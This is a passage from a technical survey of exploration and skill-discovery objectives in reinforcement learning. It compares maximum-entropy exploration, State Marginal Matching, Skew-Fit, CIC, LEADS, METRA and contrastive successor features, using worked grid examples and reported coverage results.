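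For skills, the engineer should compare the estimated mutual information with its maximum, the logarithm of the number of labels. If the estimate has reached that maximum and the ratio is still low, there is no reason to expect more training to improve coverage. If visits fall by a constant factor with each step away from the start, that suggests discounting is the cause. If trained skills cover no more of the state space than an untrained policy, the learner has probably kept to states it had already visited.

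### Rewarding the entropy of visits

Mutual information leaves out H(S|Z), the part of state entropy that the skill label does not explain. The most direct remedy is to reward all of H(S). Among the sets of four skills with equal mutual information on the 10 by 10 grid, this reward favours the widest coverage.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, developed an algorithm for this that builds up a mixture of policies. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout. Each round of training has four steps:

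1. Estimate d(s), the share of visits that the current mixture makes to each state.
2. Give each state a reward of about log (1/d(s)), with a small constant added to d(s) so that unvisited states do not earn an infinite reward.
3. Train a policy to maximise this reward.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight.

The mixture is necessary because the best policy for a fixed reward may go to the rarest state and stay there. In the five-cell corridor, one policy might settle in cell 1 and the next in cell 5, and only their mixture covers both. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen tolerance of the maximum. However, the worst-case bound on the number of rounds is very loose. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), it allows about 25 million rounds, each training a complete policy.

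Their experiments needed far fewer. They compared the method with random actions on two small control tasks, whose state spaces they divided into 90 and 64 cells, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Entropy rose with training in all three. As the mixture grew, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

The Ant experiment also shows why sample size matters. Hazan and colleagues reduced the robot's state to seven numbers and divided these into bins, which gives 194 million combinations. Uniform visits to all of them would have an entropy of 27.5 bits. But they estimated the distribution from 100,000 steps per round, and an entropy calculated from that many observations cannot exceed 16.6 bits, however well the robot explores. The count of positions on the floor is more reliable, because there are only 256 cells.

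State Marginal Matching, which supplied some of the samples for Explore, Discover and Learn, replaces the uniform distribution with any target distribution p*(s). In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) reward the agent with log p*(s) − log q(s), where q is a learned model of its visits. If the policy and the model are each trained only against the other's latest version, they can oscillate. In a grid with two hallways, the agent kept moving between the left and right halves, because q fell in each half while the agent was in the other. Lee and colleagues solve this by averaging over all earlier versions of both, and the policy to deploy is this average rather than the last one trained.

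With several skills, the reward becomes

log p*(s) − log ρ(s|z) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

where ρ(s|z) is the share of visits that skill z makes to state s. The last two terms are the mutual-information reward that VIC and DIAYN use. Lee and colleagues conclude that such methods almost match a target distribution but omit the entropy term, −log ρ(s|z), which rewards a skill for visiting states it has rarely visited.

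They also tested the method on a real three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob, with a uniform target over the knob's angles. Across five training runs with 100 evaluation episodes each, the method's agent turned the knob more often and further in both directions than an agent rewarded for varied actions. The difference in the number of rotations was only just significant (p = 0.046), but the differences in the largest angles were clearer (p = 0.019 and 0.001).

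### Entropy that the agent does not control

Rewarding H(S) gives as much credit for random outcomes as for chosen ones, as in the room whose cells the agent could only enter at random. Suppose cell 4 of the five-cell corridor has a television that shows one of 100 pictures at random, and the agent can see it only from that cell. There are then 104 states, 100 of them in cell 4, so an agent that maximises state entropy over a long run spends 96% of its time in cell 4. A sampling agent with a horizon of two, starting in cell 3, ends only 20% of its plans in cell 4, because it cannot choose the picture.

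This is consistent with the grid experiment by Lee and colleagues, where the noise changed only where the agent moved next and added no new states. Their grid had a "noisy TV" cell at the junction of its hallways. State Marginal Matching still visited all cells equally often, while agents rewarded for prediction errors or rare visits favoured a noisy area.

An engineer can avoid the problem by leaving the picture out of the state or by adjusting the target. If each picture gets a target probability of 1/500 and each of the other cells gets 1/5, the agent should spend a fifth of its time in each cell. Both solutions require the engineer to know in advance which parts of the state are irrelevant.

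### Widening the set of goals

With N skill labels, mutual information cannot exceed log₂ N bits, but an agent can avoid this limit by using states themselves as labels. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, let G be a goal state and S the state in which the agent ends, and maximise

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

If the agent always reaches its goal, H(G|S) is zero and its end states are exactly as varied as its goals. Choosing goals uniformly would then give uniform end states. But the agent does not know at first which states exist. For example, almost every possible array of pixels is an image that a robot's camera could never produce.

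Skew-Fit therefore draws goals from states the agent has already reached and gives rare ones more weight. The agent pursues its current goals, fits a model q to the states it visits, and resamples those states with weights q(s)^α, where α lies between −1 and 0. It then fits the next goal distribution to the reweighted sample. Suppose 90% of the agent's visits were to one cell and 10% to another. With α = −0.5 and an accurate model, the next goals split 75 to 25. If the agent reaches its goals, the following two rounds give 63 to 37 and 57 to 43. With α = −1, the split is even after one round, but errors in the model have a larger effect.

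The agent discovers new states when it misses a goal or when the model proposes a goal slightly beyond the states it has seen, not through reweighting itself. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution, but they assume that the agent always has some chance of reaching every valid state and that its end states are at least as varied as its goals. In a large building, the agent may have to learn how to open a door before the first assumption holds in practice.

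The Skew-Fit paper tested goal setting separately from goal reaching in a world of four rooms, 11 by 11 units. Every episode started in the same room, and a simulated policy reached its goals with an error of 0.06 units. Over nine runs, Skew-Fit's goals became nearly uniform, with entropy close to the 6.92-bit maximum for the 121 cells used for measurement. Without reweighting, most goals stayed near the start. On a real robot that learned to open a door from camera images, Skew-Fit succeeded almost every time after five and a half hours, while the same method without Skew-Fit had only begun to open the door after five hours.

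Pong and colleagues' objective handles the television correctly, because a picture the agent cannot produce on demand increases H(G|S). But their goal-setting step depends only on how rare a state is. With α = −1, it would set 96% of the goals in the television cell, and most of those would be pictures the agent could match only by luck.

### Adding exploration to skills

CIC, the method of Laskin and colleagues, keeps abstract skill labels but rewards varied transitions between states. It estimates the entropy of the transitions from the distance between each one and its nearest neighbours. The reward grows with the logarithm of these distances, so an agent that makes a thousand distinguishable movements within a millimetre receives less reward than one whose movements are far apart. However, CIC measures distance in a representation learned by a neural network, so the distances are not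 in metres.

The same network learns to match transitions with skills, and the method uses mutual information through this matching. Laskin and colleagues also tried adding the match to the agent's reward. Over eight tasks with three runs each, the average score was 0.62 with the matching term and 0.78 with entropy alone. In the final version, mutual information therefore shapes the representation but is not directly rewarded.

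On twelve robot tasks, CIC scored 0.77 relative to an expert after brief further training, compared with 0.65 for an agent that was rewarded for entropy but learned no skills, and 0.40 for DIAYN. Laskin and colleagues did not measure coverage, and performance on these tasks also depends on other factors.

*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* measures coverage. The paper's method, LEADS, estimates how likely each skill is to reach a state from a given starting point, relative to how often the agent visits that state overall. For each skill, it then selects a target from the states that skill has visited, favouring those that the current skill reaches often but that the other current skills and earlier versions of all the skills rarely reach. Training makes the skill more likely to reach its target and the other skills less likely to reach it. Because LEADS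 replaces the average over visited states with these targets, its objective is no longer a lower bound on mutual information, as the paper acknowledges.

The table shows average coverage over five runs, with six skills per method. For the robots, the count uses a few important variables, such as the position of the gripper or puck. Each figure is a percentage of the highest number of cells visited in any single run, so 100% does not necessarily mean every reachable cell.

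| Method | Easy maze | U-shaped maze | Hard maze | Arm, reaching | Finger | Arm, sliding a puck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 81 | 55 | 44 | 68 | 54 | 52 |
| State Marginal Matching | 100 | 71 | 53 | 22 | 30 | 55 |
| LSD | 100 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 73 | 64 |
| CSD | 97 | 80 | 64 | 71 | 93 | 65 |
| METRA | 93 | 78 | 55 | 69 | 80 | 51 |
| LEADS | 100 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 82 | 91 |

LEADS has the highest coverage, or ties for it, in five of the six tasks, and the gap is large in the hard maze. DIAYN, the closest to plain mutual information, does poorly in the mazes but covers far more than State Marginal Matching in two of the robot tasks. In all six tasks, it also beats Random Network Distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a neural network predicts badly. Mutual information can therefore beat a method designed for exploration in practice, even though it may not encourage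 exploration on its own. The coverage figures count cells and do not show how evenly the agents visited them.

### Rewarding distance travelled

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart states are, so LSD, CSD and METRA add a measure of distance. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The earlier methods, LSD and CSD, used the Euclidean distance between states' coordinates, or a scaled version of it, which means little for camera images. METRA instead uses the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other.

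In practice, METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and each skill z is a direction in that space. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z

subject to the condition that φ changes by at most 1 in a single step. The terms of the sum cancel except for the first and last states, which leaves (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, the distance the agent has moved in the skill's direction. Suppose a long corridor has one skill for each direction. If each skill takes one step and stops, the reward is 1, and if each walks ten steps, it is 10. The final state's mutual information with the skill is 1 bit in both cases. In the construction that packs unlimited information into a small region, every state is one step from the start, so no skill could earn more than 1.

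Travelling far still doesn't guarantee even coverage. Suppose an agent with two skills starts in the middle of a corridor of 101 cells, and each run lasts 200 steps. With discounting, the best behaviour for each skill is to walk straight to its end of the corridor and wait there. The agent enters 100 of the 101 cells after the start, but 76% of its visits are to the two end cells, so the entropy ratio is only 0.48.

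METRA, by Park and colleagues, covers the few dimensions along which states are furthest apart in time, such as a robot's position on the floor. They do not aim for uniform visits to every state, which they argue is infeasible for complex robots because an agent could spend forever finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. This is often a sensible choice for an engineer who wants a robot to visit many places, but not for one who needs data on every leg position.

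### Whether mutual information can match METRA

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues argue that METRA's success does not require abandoning mutual information. They show that METRA's algorithm limits only the average squared change in φ, not the change in every step. When they trained METRA on the Ant robot for 20 million steps, the average was 0.988, close to the predicted value of 1, while individual changes varied widely. With this weaker limit, METRA learns φ by approximately maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and skills.

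That bound has two parts. The first rewards a transition for pointing in the direction of the agent's own skill, and the second subtracts a term for how well the transition would also fit randomly chosen skills. METRA uses both parts to learn φ but only the first to reward the agent. Zheng and colleagues call the second part an "anti-exploration term".

Leaving out the subtracted term removes the limit on the reward, as a case with two skills, z = +1 and z = −1, shows. If φ changes by Δ in the skill's direction, the complete reward is Δ − ln cosh Δ nats. This is 0.82 bits for Δ = 1 and 0.97 bits for Δ = 2, and it never exceeds 1 bit, the usual maximum for two labels. The complete reward therefore barely increases once a movement is large enough to identify the skill, whereas without the subtracted term the reward is Δ, which keeps growing with the movement.

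Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which learns φ by maximising the bound directly but also drops the subtracted term from the agent's reward. They compared it with METRA, CIC, DIAYN and two other skill methods on six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. They measured exploration by counting the distinct positions the robot visited. CSF performed about as well as METRA on most tasks, and both beat the other methods in most settings. When they put the subtracted term back, so that the agent maximised plain mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. It also failed with three other ways of scoring how well a transition matches a skill.

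These results support the argument that mutual information is enough to learn a useful representation, but not its use as the agent's only reward. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that maximising mutual information alone may be insufficient for diverse skills.

METRA was among the best methods in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but in the comparison with LEADS it reached only 55% coverage in the hard maze, less than LSD. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Moving as far as possible in a fixed direction works well for a robot on open ground, but in the mazes hitting a wall ended the episode. The LEADS comparison also gave every method only six skills, while Zheng and colleagues drew skills from a continuous range of directions. They did not test LEADS, so it is unclear which method is better for a robot that has to both walk and find its way around walls.

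Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Ji and colleagues analyse what empowerment measures but do not compare coverage, and coverage was not the main measure in their SEE experiments either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining objectives with different weaknesses, as CIC and LEADS already do. A fair test would give each method the same number of skills and the same training time, and report the entropy of visits as well as the number of cells visited.
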